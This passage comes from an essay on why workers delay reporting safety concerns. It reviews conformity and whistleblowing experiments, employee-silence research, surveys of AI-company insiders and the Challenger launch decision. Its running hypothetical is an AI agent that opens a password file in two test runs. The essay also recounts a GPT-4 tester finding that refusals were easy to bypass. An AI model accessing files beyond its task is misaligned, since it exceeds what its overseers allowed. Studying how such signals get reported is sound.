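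Unlike the students in Asch's experiments, engineers can also discuss their reasons. Two engineers who read the transcript together may find out within minutes which of them misread it. An ally who has seen the same behaviour in a separate test gives an engineer more evidence as well as the courage to speak up.

Loyalty to a team may make disagreement harder than it was among Asch's students. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, in which people conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Having something at stake reduces conformity somewhat. In *The power of social influence*, a more recent replication, the error rate was 33% in the standard version and 25% when participants earned money for correct answers. An engineer has a lot at stake, but some of it favors conforming, because her colleagues influence her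 pay and prospects.

### Stronger evidence and bad news

Few experiments vary the strength of the evidence directly. Brink, Lowe and Victoravich did so in *The Effect of Evidence Strength and Internal Rewards on Intentions to Report Fraud in the Dodd-Frank Regulatory Environment* (2013). Their participants read about a suspected fraud, with weak or strong evidence, and said how likely they would be to report it. They were more inclined to report when the evidence was strong, and more inclined to report inside the company than to the financial regulator.

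That fits the threshold formula, but it doesn't show that people ask for too much evidence. To show that, a researcher would have to compare the probability at which people report with the probability at which a report becomes worthwhile. The second probability depends on harms that are as open to dispute in an invented fraud as in the previous section's examples. The participants also received their evidence ready-made, whereas a tester has to judge how strong hers is and can usually collect more.

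The experiments closest to AI development are about software projects in trouble. Mark Keil, H. Jeff Smith and their colleagues have spent years studying the "mum effect", people's reluctance to pass on bad news. In these experiments, participants role-play someone working on a failing project and say whether they would report its true state.

In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (2001), Smith, Keil and Depledge varied how much damage a project's failure would do and whether somebody had behaved wrongly. Both affected whether participants thought someone ought to report the problem. This suggests that engineers may feel less obliged to report AI safety concerns, because many of them involve no wrongdoing. For example, nobody at the company had broken a rule when the tester's agent opened the password file.

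Later experiments tested whether people are more willing to report a problem when they have less to lose or can't hide it. In Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), being able to blame an outside supplier made American participants more willing to report, but had no clear effect on South Koreans. Tan, Smith and colleagues (2003) compared participants in the United States and Singapore. People were more willing to report when the organisation had a supportive climate, and when they couldn't have hidden the problem from their managers anyway. Someone who holds the only two transcripts of an odd result could hide it quite easily.

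These findings are all based on what people said they would do in an imaginary project. They also concern news known to be bad, such as a schedule the team can't meet. A weak signal is harder to report in one respect, because it may turn out to be nothing, but it may also be easier to raise, since doubting the system doesn't have to mean admitting failure.

Reporting also depends on whether observers understand the harm. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) ran a laboratory game in which an employee could report law-breaking that benefited the firm and hurt the public. Financial rewards made reporting more likely. The prospect of being judged by others made reporting more likely when those people knew about the harm, and less likely when they didn't. Colleagues who can't see why two runs in two hundred might matter are more like the people who didn't know. A short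 explanation of the possible damage could therefore help the reporter as well as whoever triages the report.

### What people predict and what they do

Most of the evidence in the last few paragraphs comes from people's predictions about themselves. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) reports an experiment at VU University in Amsterdam that tested how far such predictions can be trusted.

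A stern, formally dressed experimenter told each student about an earlier study in which people had spent time cut off from all sight and sound. They had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had refused to stop when two of them asked him to. He said he wanted to repeat the study with students, and asked the student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the harmful effects. He also said that a university committee was still deciding whether to allow the study and wanted students' opinions. The next room contained a computer, some of the committee's forms and a mailbox. The experimenter left the student there for seven minutes. Anyone who thought the study was unethical could tick a box on a form and post it anonymously.

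The researchers then described this situation in detail to 138 other students at the university and asked them what they and the average student would do.

| | What students predicted for themselves | What they predicted for the average student | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message and reported nothing | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused, but reported nothing | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
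| Reported the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Only 14 of the 149 participants reported the study, and nine of those had first written the message to persuade their friends. In total, 123 participants (83%) wrote that message. With 14 cases, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%, far below 64.5%.

The students had heard about the harm from the man responsible, could report it anonymously, and had time to think. Proof of a problem evidently doesn't guarantee that people will report it. Participants who complied tended to say that the experimenter had asked them to or that this was the task, while those who refused or reported talked about their own responsibility. The groups did not differ detectably on any of six standard personality traits, though the researchers say they would have needed more than 250 participants to detect smaller differences.

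Part of the gap may arise because the students making predictions had a description of the whole situation, while those in the laboratory had to notice the forms and work out their purpose while dealing with an awkward request. The researchers believe that many of the 21 who refused never paid attention to the forms or the mailbox. Participants could also reasonably suppose that the committee knew about the risks, because it was already examining the study. An employee who assumes that the safety team has already seen an alarm is in much the same position.

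In *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran compared intentions to report wrongdoing with actual reporting, using 193 correlations from 26 samples with a total of 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had reported. Something that strongly affects answers to a questionnaire may therefore have a much weaker effect on behaviour. Because they didn't follow the same people from intention to action, their result doesn't show how many people who say they would report fail to do so.

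The direction of the effects in the fraud and software experiments therefore deserves more trust than their size. A company that asks its staff whether they would report a safety concern will also get answers like those of the 138 students. Bocchiaro and his colleagues accept that scenarios can work for familiar situations. An engineer who files bug reports every week can probably predict fairly well whether she will file the next one. She has much less experience to help her predict whether she would ask an executive to delay a major release because of two strange transcripts.

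### The manner of the person in charge

In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Salazar and colleagues tested whether medical students would challenge a senior surgeon's mistake. They had 55 students assist the surgeon in a simulated operation. Following a script, he encouraged randomly chosen students to speak up and discouraged the rest, then later made a deliberate error. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) challenged him, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group.

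The difference is 52 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 30 to 75), a large effect for a few sentences from the surgeon. Because his behavior was randomized, bolder students choosing friendlier teachers can't easily explain the result, which is a constant worry in studies that only compare teams in real workplaces.

The experiment had no group with a neutral surgeon, so it can't show whether encouragement helped, discouragement hurt, or both. If most students would have spoken up to a neutral surgeon, a company would gain most by restraining its harshest managers. If few would have, ordinary politeness isn't enough and managers have to ask for doubts. The students also knew the surgeon only briefly. One friendly remark may matter less to an engineer who has watched the same manager react to bad news for two years.

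The student also had only a few minutes to challenge the error, with a simulated patient on the table, and so couldn't collect proof slowly as a tester can. A manager's manner might affect a tester differently. A discouraging manager might lead her to run another 500 tests before she says anything, which would look like diligence to others. An experiment that counted only whether she eventually reported would miss the delay.

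### From the laboratory to an AI company

Recent experiments resemble AI work only slightly more than earlier ones did. In a 2025 study by Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, online workers did a job much like the data labelling that many AI systems depend on, but they had no doubts to raise and no manager who might resent hearing them.

*Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) cites a well-established definition in which a whistleblower is a member of the organisation. The Amsterdam participants were students who came to a laboratory for about 40 minutes and received €7 or course credit. They had little to lose, because the experimenter couldn't dismiss them, pass them over for promotion or leave them out of interesting projects. Fear of such consequences could make employees report even less often than the students did. But employees also have things that encourage reporting,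 including expert knowledge, colleagues they trust, and weeks in which to change their minds. Nobody knows which influences are stronger, so 9.4% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for an AI company, and the true figure may not be lower.

The experiments also don't let participants decide whether to investigate further, the decision that matters most to someone with a weak signal. The students in the smoke could wait, but they had no second instrument to test the air. Participants in the fraud scenarios couldn't ask for another week to check the accounts. An engineer who delays a report to gather evidence may be avoiding an unpleasant conversation or sensibly checking her concern first, and these experiments can't show which.

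The experiments also leave out false alarms. The researchers staged the smoke, the wrong answers about the lines and the surgeon's mistake, so speaking up was always right. In a company, many suspicions are wrong. A manner that raises reports of real faults from 30% to 82% might also triple the number of mistaken reports, but the surgical experiment has no figures on this.

The experiments also ended once somebody had spoken, so they offer no evidence about triage.

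An AI company could fill some of these gaps itself. It could plant harmless faults in some of the systems its staff test, and randomly choose which team leaders begin by asking for half-formed doubts. It would then count the real faults reported, the false alarms, the days before each report and the extra runs people did first. Staff would have to know in advance that such exercises take place, or they might reasonably feel tricked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 30% to 50%, the company would need about 90 testers in each group, and more if members of the same team tend to behave alike.

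## What workers say about keeping quiet

In interviews and questionnaires, researchers have asked employees, mostly at ordinary companies and occasionally at AI companies, what they were thinking when they put off raising a concern. Experiments can't show this, although they can show that a calm colleague or a discouraging boss changes how many people speak up. Employees' answers are imperfect evidence because people forget, choose what to admit, and don't always know why they kept quiet.

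### Unwritten rules

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, wanted to know why people hold back even suggestions that would help their employer. They began with interviews at a large corporation, which pointed to specific beliefs about when speaking up is risky or out of place. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, a later study of the same beliefs, describe five:

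- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Whoever built something will take criticism of it personally.
- You must not challenge or expose your boss in front of his superiors.
- You should take a problem to the boss in private before you mention it in a group.
- Pointing out problems will harm your career.

People may learn these rules from parents, teachers and sports coaches, long before their first job. Once they have a rule, they stop checking whether it holds where they now work. They can follow it without feeling frightened. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that the reluctance can instead feel like "a sense of inappropriateness".

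The tester with two odd runs in two hundred could lose a lot of time to these rules. She has little data and no fix, so she keeps testing. The engineer who built the agent sits near her and might be offended. Her boss's boss will be at the release meeting, so she waits to speak to her boss privately, but her boss is away until Thursday. Each delay seems like good manners or good practice, but the release is only ten days away. The demand for a solution is especially hard for her to meet because she can show that the agent opened the password file long before anyone knows why.

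### Is it the rule or the boss?

Interviews at one corporation can't show how common a belief is, so Detert and Edmondson followed them with a survey. In two more studies, they developed questionnaires to measure agreement with the five rules. People who agreed with the rules were more silent at work, even after controlling for personality, attitudes and working conditions that earlier research had linked to silence.

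People may believe such rules because their boss punishes anyone who breaks them, in which case the boss is the real cause. Knoll and colleagues tested this with 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations in Portugal. Employees rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with ten statements about the rules, how open their manager was to hearing about problems, and how much they had kept quiet over the past six weeks out of fear or because they thought nothing would change. The researchers averaged each team's ratings of its manager.

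| Difference between employees | Silence from fear | Silence from resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Manager one point more open | −0.49 | −0.75 |
| The same, after allowing for the rules | −0.40 | −0.69 |
| One point more agreement with the rules, equally open managers | +0.59 | +0.42 |

So the boss matters a good deal, and the rules matter too. If the rules only reflected the boss, the last row would be close to zero. The effect is moderate, though. Among members of the same team, differences in agreement with the rules were associated with about 9% of the differences in silence from fear and 5% of those in silence from resignation.

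Teammates also tended to hold similar beliefs, and nearly a quarter of the variation in the rules was between teams. Knoll and colleagues suggest that a team can learn a rule together, for example by watching how a manager responds to a challenging remark in a meeting. They talk about it over lunch until everyone knows how things work, and then stop. But teammates may also think alike because managers hire people like themselves, or because those who disagreed have left.

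This study measured the boss's behaviour by employees' perceptions of it. Employees answered all the questions in one survey, so someone who had already kept quiet out of fear could have adopted the rule afterwards to make sense of it. Supervisors' ratings offer a partial check. Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, found that more of the rules predicted employees' own ratings of how much they spoke up than predicted their supervisors' ratings. Supervisors miss things too, but the difference suggests that some of the link between the rules and speaking up exists only in how employees describe themselves.

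The Portuguese results are also weakest for the rule about solid data. Within teams, people who agreed with one rule did not reliably agree with the others, and the solid-data rule was one of two that fitted poorly with the rest. This may be because an employee who thinks nobody should present half-researched ideas could be protecting herself or could simply be conscientious, and the questionnaire doesn't distinguish between the two. The statements also concern ideas and suggestions, and someone can believe that a proposal for a new product needs thorough research but still report a gas smell immediately. Nobody has used this questionnaire to show that the solid-data rule by itself delays safety reports.

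### Forty people and their reasons

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, asked people directly why they had kept quiet. They interviewed 40 full-time employees for 25 to 45 minutes each. The employees worked in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising, and all were part-time MBA students at a university in a large city. They had volunteered after hearing what the study was about.

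Of the 40, 34 had at some time felt unable to raise an issue with someone above them. About half said they were generally comfortable raising concerns in their current job. Nearly a quarter said they were not comfortable at all, and the rest could speak only to some people or about some subjects. They gave these reasons, usually more than one each:

| Reason for keeping quiet | People | Share of the 40 |
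|---|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 13 | 32.5% |
| Others would see them as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 12 | 30% |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 12 | 30% |
| Damage to a relationship | 11 | 27.5% |
| Futility | 10 | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 | 22.5% |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 8 | 20% |
| An unsupportive or distant supervisor | 8 | 20% |

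A sample of 40 people is too small to rank these reasons reliably. Even if these MBA students were a random sample of employees, the margin of error would run from about 18% to 45% for the troublemaker label and from about 12% to 38% for retaliation.

The interviews are more useful for showing why workers fear a bad label. One woman in financial services said that people known for being difficult found it very hard to get any work done, and that many of them left. According to Milliken and colleagues, a person with a bad label loses credibility and is left out of discussions. Coworkers then stop cooperating with her, and her work and chances of promotion suffer. This can happen without anyone deciding to punish her. A policy against retaliation would do little about it, because such a policy forbids acts like dismissal but doesn't cover coworkers becoming distant.

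Lack of proof isn't among the eight reasons, which doesn't fit the idea that people wait because they want hard evidence. The subjects people discussed probably explain its absence. The most common was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, and 27.5% mentioned pay. One employee had a colleague who went to the opera for three hours during the working day, and a complaint like that doesn't need further testing. Milliken and colleagues also asked about issues that people felt they couldn't raise, which would tend to leave out doubts that people were still checking. The top reason in the table, being new or junior, comes closest to a lack of evidence. These people didn't expect others to take them seriously, and may not have fully trusted their own judgement either.

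Some of the concerns were closer to those an engineer might have. A third of the sample had kept quiet about problems with how the organisation worked or performed, or about ideas for improving it. A man at a non-profit said that staff generally didn't tell the project directors when there were holes in the research process.

### Fear or futility

A company that wants to hear more concerns would like to know whether workers are afraid or have given up. In the interviews, ten people mentioned futility and nine mentioned retaliation, though fear also includes worry about being labeled or damaging a relationship. In the Portuguese survey, the average scores for silence from fear and silence from resignation were almost the same, at 2.51 and 2.56. People who scored high on one usually scored high on the other, so many may not separate the two as clearly as researchers do.

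The largest body of evidence is in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), which combined earlier studies and found that how much people speak up is almost unrelated to how much they hold back. The correlation was −0.15, so either one accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. A person can't both raise and withhold the same concern at the same moment, but over several months she can do a lot of both. For example, an engineer can file ten bug reports a week and never mention the thing that worries her most.

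The two behaviours also have different predictors. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the paper for practitioners, gives these figures from the 162 papers in the analysis:

| Share of the predictable differences in | Due to belief that speaking up has an effect | Due to psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking up | 67% | 28% |
| Holding back | 11% | 85% |

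These percentages are shares of the differences in silence that the analysis could predict, so safety does not explain 85% of all silence. If the analysis predicted 20% of the differences, safety would account for 17 percentage points and a sense of impact for about two. The evidence on silence also comes from fewer respondents, about 12,500 compared with more than 50,000 for speaking up. But Sherf and colleagues found the same pattern when they followed people for six months. How much people spoke up or held back did not predict how safe or influential they felt later, which makes it less likely that their behavior caused those feelings.

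On these figures, fear explains holding back much better than futility does. However, this kind of analysis can only detect the effect of beliefs that differ from one person to another. If everybody in a company is sure that management ignores warnings, futility may be the main reason for silence there and still not predict who stays silent. A reason can therefore be common without distinguishing silent people from others, which may be part of why *The Bridge*, a publication of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, can cite Hao and colleagues (2022) for the view that apathy may be more common than fear.

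In the formula for the reporting threshold, fear and futility are interchangeable. Suppose an engineer's embarrassment if she is wrong equals her credit if she is right, so her threshold is 50%. If she gets credit only when someone acts on a true report, and she thinks the chance of that is one in four, her expected credit falls to a quarter and her threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. Quadrupling the embarrassment instead would have the same effect. If Sherf and colleagues are right, fear and futility affect real people differently, and the formula is too simple to capture the difference.

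Reasons for keeping quiet also differ between countries. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence* summarises Elizabeth Morrison's 2023 review of 158 papers, including a study of 33 countries. Where people more readily accept large differences in power, employees in that study more often reported keeping quiet because they felt resigned or wanted to protect others, but no more often because they were afraid. The review also describes evidence that raising a problem makes people more anxious, while making a suggestion makes them proud. Safety concerns are usually problems, so research on suggestions may understate how unpleasant they are to raise.

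Morrison's more basic complaint is that the usual questionnaires mostly measure whether people offer ideas for improving the work, and leave out misconduct, harassment and fraud. The evidence on fear and futility therefore comes largely from ordinary workplace matters, and it is uncertain how well it applies to a warning that could delay a major release.

Workers who believe that speaking up is futile are sometimes right. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes research in which managers avoided asking for input because they had no authority to act on it and faced short-term pressure to deliver. A team leader at an AI company who can't move a release date is in that position. His staff may notice that he never asks about their concerns and conclude, correctly, that telling him won't change the date. He could still pass a concern on, but they may not know that he would.

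### What AI and software workers report

Several studies from before the current generation of AI agents describe people who raised concerns but couldn't get them resolved. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder and colleagues collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees in software, ranging from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. Insecure personal circumstances and company incentives limited what they could do, and even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't get a problem resolved. Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners and found that fairness work often relied on improvised processes and individual advocates.

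*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) comes closest to describing the solid-data rule. Ali and colleagues studied employees whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. These employees struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches. Their companies also set goals and gave rewards according to metrics, and ethical problems were hard to express as numbers. Such a system of targets has the same effect as an unwritten rule about data, even if nobody believes in the rule.

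More recent evidence comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports worried insiders at AI companies. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results of a survey in August 2025 in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview. The group sent survey links for particular companies through its own network and directly to people, then added a public call for responses. Answers were anonymous. Among the insiders who had responded so far:

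- about half had little confidence in their own ability to judge how serious a risk was;
- all doubted that a government body would understand their concern or act on it;
- more than 90% couldn't name a single organisation that supports whistleblowers;
- most didn't know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy.

Koch presented these results as percentages, and how reliable they are depends on how many people answered. If 20 people did, "about half" could mean anything from 27% to 73% of insiders, even with a random sample. With 200, the range would be 43% to 57%. But the sample wasn't random, and a whistleblower organisation's network probably contains more worried people than a typical AI company does. A survey with "whistleblower" in its name will also attract some people and scare off others, perhaps especially the most frightened employees.

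Even so, the first result matters here because it concerns a doubt that Milliken's interviews hardly covered. One respondent, in Koch's paraphrase, found it hard to tell appropriate concerns from inappropriate ones and saw a risk of turning minor issues into major crises. Another, a senior employee in a safety role at a leading AI company, called the inability to judge severity an extremely high barrier. Junior staff often rated it lower, possibly because they work on more clearly defined problems, though Koch warned that the difference might be an accident of a small sample. In the MBA interviews, by contrast, new and junior people gave their inexperience as a reason for silence. If the difference Koch found is real, promoting people or giving them more training won't necessarily make them more confident about ambiguous results from AI systems.

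However, people who doubt their judgement don't necessarily stay silent because of it. An insider with little confidence in her ability to assess risks may report everything for that reason. To link doubt to silence, researchers would have to ask people about a particular observation: how likely they thought it was that the problem was real, whether they told anyone, and how long they waited.

AIWI later developed a survey with Coventry University that comes closer to this. AIWI asks employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what they know about possible concerns, what stops people from raising them, how people evaluate them, and which channels they use. To keep out impostors, the survey includes trivial questions that only someone inside such a company could answer. All the questions are optional, and respondents don't have to name their employer. That protects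 them but will make it harder to tell whether a particular company has a problem. AIWI says it doesn't plan to rank the companies, but it has promised to publish a report.

### A tester who got no answers

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, described having the same doubt himself in his interview with Koch. In late 2022 he was one of perhaps two dozen outsiders testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. OpenAI gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, and they found the refusals trivially easy to get round. Labenz worried that the model's abilities had advanced much further than the company's means of controlling it. He didn't think it was powerful enough to do irreversible damage, but he couldn't tell how worried he should be.

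He asked whether OpenAI had a standard that the model must meet before release, and whether it had a release date in mind, but nobody would tell him. He then described the situation to friends who worked on AI safety, and one of them suggested he go to OpenAI's board. After he spoke to a board member, OpenAI dropped him from the testing programme, saying he had talked to outsiders.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few weeks later, Labenz saw that it had better safeguards than the ones he had been shown. He now thinks the refusal to answer his questions left him with a much worse impression than the facts deserved. OpenAI might have prevented the false part of his alarm by telling him what it was working on. He also says he later saw great improvements in how OpenAI treats outside testers.

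This account is Labenz's own recollection of events almost three years earlier, and it doesn't include OpenAI's side. Labenz also donates to Koch's group and helps it raise funds. He says he had it easier than an employee because he had no salary or shares at stake. He remained uncertain because he lacked information that other people had, so he went outside the company for a second opinion. An employee with less time, or without friends in the field, might have dropped the matter.

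### How colleagues' doubts reach people

These accounts rarely describe colleagues examining the evidence and finding it weak. One of Milliken's interviewees suggested new ideas at a meeting, and the senior managers looked at him as if he were crazy. Unkind emails followed, and he now thinks carefully before he speaks. His account doesn't show whether the ideas were any good, and he seems to have learned more about the managers than about the ideas. A tester who gets a reaction like that can't correct her mistake, because nobody has told her what it was.

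Others had only heard about such reactions. A woman in financial services knew that a colleague had raised the same issue with their boss and been dismissed, so she assumed anyone else would be too and never tried. In terms of the threshold model, a boss's scepticism can raise the reporting threshold of people who only hear about it.

Of the 34 people who had felt unable to speak up, 26 said that co-workers knew about the issue and were also uneasy about raising it. Milliken and colleagues counted an answer as a yes only if the person gave some grounds for it, such as what co-workers had said in private. These teams had therefore already begun to pool weak signals. They had discussed the issue and agreed, but no one had told the person who could act. The interviewees' bosses, hearing nothing, may have assumed that all was well.

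Sometimes it is managers who stay silent. A man at an electronics firm complained that part of a system didn't work properly, that all his colleagues shared his frustration, and that "nobody in Texas is responding." The staff may well have reported the problem, in which case the failure lay with whoever received the report. Similarly, Koch recalled figures from the SEC, the US financial regulator, showing that more than 70% of the people who bring it a concern have raised it inside their company first, though they are an unusual group because they persisted.

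### When people don't know their own reasons

All these studies rely on people to report either that they kept quiet or why they did. Milliken's interviewees may have misremembered, since the events they described might have been years old. Milliken and colleagues think that the interviewees' wish to look good would, if anything, have led them to underreport their silence, because MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak up.

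A deeper difficulty is that people may know a rule without noticing that they are following it. Knoll and colleagues make this distinction about the unwritten rules. An employee can easily say whether she thinks it is wise to present an under-researched idea. But she may not realize that this belief kept her quiet on a particular occasion, and might say instead that she was busy or that it wasn't her area. Students in Asch's line experiments similarly denied that an ally was the reason for their independence. Detert and Edmondson partly avoid this problem by measuring the beliefs and the silence separately and looking for a connection that people needn't be aware of. The interviews can't do that, but they can reveal reasons that no one had thought to include in a questionnaire.

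Waiting for proof is particularly easy to miss with either method. Respondents to the Portuguese survey said whether they had kept quiet out of fear or because nothing would change. A tester who spent those six weeks running more tests might truthfully answer no to both, since she didn't think she was keeping quiet and planned to report as soon as she had solid evidence. An interviewer who asked about issues she felt unable to raise might not hear about the delay either. It would be visible in her test logs, which record the day she first saw the odd run and how many more runs she did before telling anyone.

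## Challenger and Columbia: engineers asked to prove danger

After two Space Shuttle accidents, investigators questioned people who had discussed engineers' concerns beforehand. Their findings show how those concerns were handled in meetings, which surveys of employees reveal little about. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven crew members died in each accident. In both cases, engineers had raised a serious concern in time but with incomplete data, and managers expected them to show that the danger was real.

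### The joint and the cold

Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built Challenger's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition the joint opened slightly, and the rubber had to fill the gap within a fraction of a second or hot gas would get past it, which engineers call blow-by. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

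On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C), far colder than for any earlier flight. Thiokol's engineers knew the following, much of it from tests and inspections that Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, describe in detail:

- In January 1985, a shuttle had flown with its rings at a calculated 53°F (12°C). Gas got past the first ring in two joints and burnt the grease behind it black, in one case around 110 degrees of the ring's circumference.
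- In October 1985, another had flown with its rings at 75°F (24°C). It had blow-by too, but the grease was light grey and covered only 30 to 40 degrees.
- In a bench test, a colleague squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved them apart. At 100°F the rubber kept touching both plates. It lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F.
- In four test firings on the ground, with rings at 47 to 50°F, the joints had held.

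The evidence therefore pointed both ways, and there was very little of it from real flights.

### From no to yes in half an hour

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs that evening from testimony. At 8:45 pm Florida time, a telephone conference began between the launch site, Thiokol's staff in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F.

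Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness" in their data. He had been trying to get more measurements since October. Someone else pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on the flight at 75°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, argued that the second ring would seal the joint if the first did not. He also objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. By his own account, he may have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, at first backed his engineers, then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah.

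Thiokol's private discussion lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, who had done the bench test, argued against the launch with a sketch and photographs until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves. At about 11 pm Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line replied.

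Given what Hardy had said, Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation. Its engineers had already convinced their own managers, who changed their minds after NASA, their customer, objected. Lund later explained that Thiokol was used to defending its claim that a rocket was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol could not do.

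Some participants didn't notice any such reversal of the burden of proof. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, thought the discussion was much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy said nobody in his right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Robison and colleagues, who quote both men, reply that the boosters would be firing below the 40°F limit of their certification, so NASA could hardly have called them ready without assuming they would work unless the engineers could show they would fail.

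The proof that Lund was looking for didn't exist. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had held in the cold. If Boisjoly had claimed that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong about those five. The cold made a failure more likely but not certain, so no amount of work that night could have proved that one would happen.

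Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, made a different argument that might have been harder to dismiss. He could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature he understood the motor to be qualified for. Mulloy answered that the 40°F rule applied to the average temperature of the propellant. McDonald thought this was absurd, because that much propellant hardly cools in a few hours. But he was arguing with the NASA managers in Florida while his colleagues in Utah had their line on mute.

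### Who never heard about it

After the engineers' managers overruled them, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, decided not to take their objection to the next level of NASA, as he later confirmed to the commission. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, knew nothing about it before the launch. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by phone shortly before midnight about bad weather in the area where ships were to recover the boosters. He didn't mention the rings, because he considered that question settled at his own level and no launch rule had been broken.

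William Lucas, the director of Marshall, first heard about Thiokol's concern at about seven that evening, before the main telephone conference. When he asked about it at five the next morning, he learned that Thiokol and Marshall had settled it in favour of launching. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

Some people also kept concerns to themselves or told only their peers. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, came to believe in late 1985 that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. When the commission asked if he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." On the morning of the launch, an inspection team measured about 8°F (−13°C) on the surface of the right-hand booster, the one whose joint failed. The team didn't report this because no launch rule covered surface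 temperature.

### How a fault became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation that doesn't assume anyone was reckless. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which introduced the term "normalisation of deviance". People gradually come to accept a departure from their original standards because each time they accept it, nothing terrible happens. Eventually they no longer see it as a departure.

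The history of the O-rings fits this well. The designers had expected no erosion of the rings. When hot gas began eroding them, engineers worked out how much erosion a ring could survive, and flights continued within that limit. The Rogers Commission heard that managers at one stage relied on a worst-case prediction of 0.090 inches of erosion and on tests in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches eroded, a margin of about 5%. In July 1985 NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and the top two levels of management didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

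Every safe landing seemed to support this reasoning, but the evidence was weak. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.96^24 ≈ 0.38).

Vaughan also argued that the engineers' own professional norms worked against them. In their culture, a technical argument had to rest on numbers, and a judgement without them counted as little more than a feeling. Boisjoly had direct evidence, because he had seen the black grease himself, but he couldn't turn it into a failure rate. He also weakened his case by reusing a chart, unchanged from an earlier presentation, that included the reasons for continuing to fly. The norm resembles the unwritten rule about solid data that Detert and Edmondson found among office workers, except that here both sides openly shared it. Boisjoly told the commission that management had every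 right to hear an engineer and then decide, so he saw no point in doing more.

The Rogers Commission put more weight on pressure, finding that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly felt that pressure in the tone of the call. Mason said Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, and Lund remembered the managers' final discussion as calm and rational, but both had reason to describe it that way after seven people had died. The managers also privately discussed tests in which rings had still sealed after someone cut large pieces out of them. Those tests were relevant to erosion but did less to answer Boisjoly's fear that a stiff ring would move too slowly.

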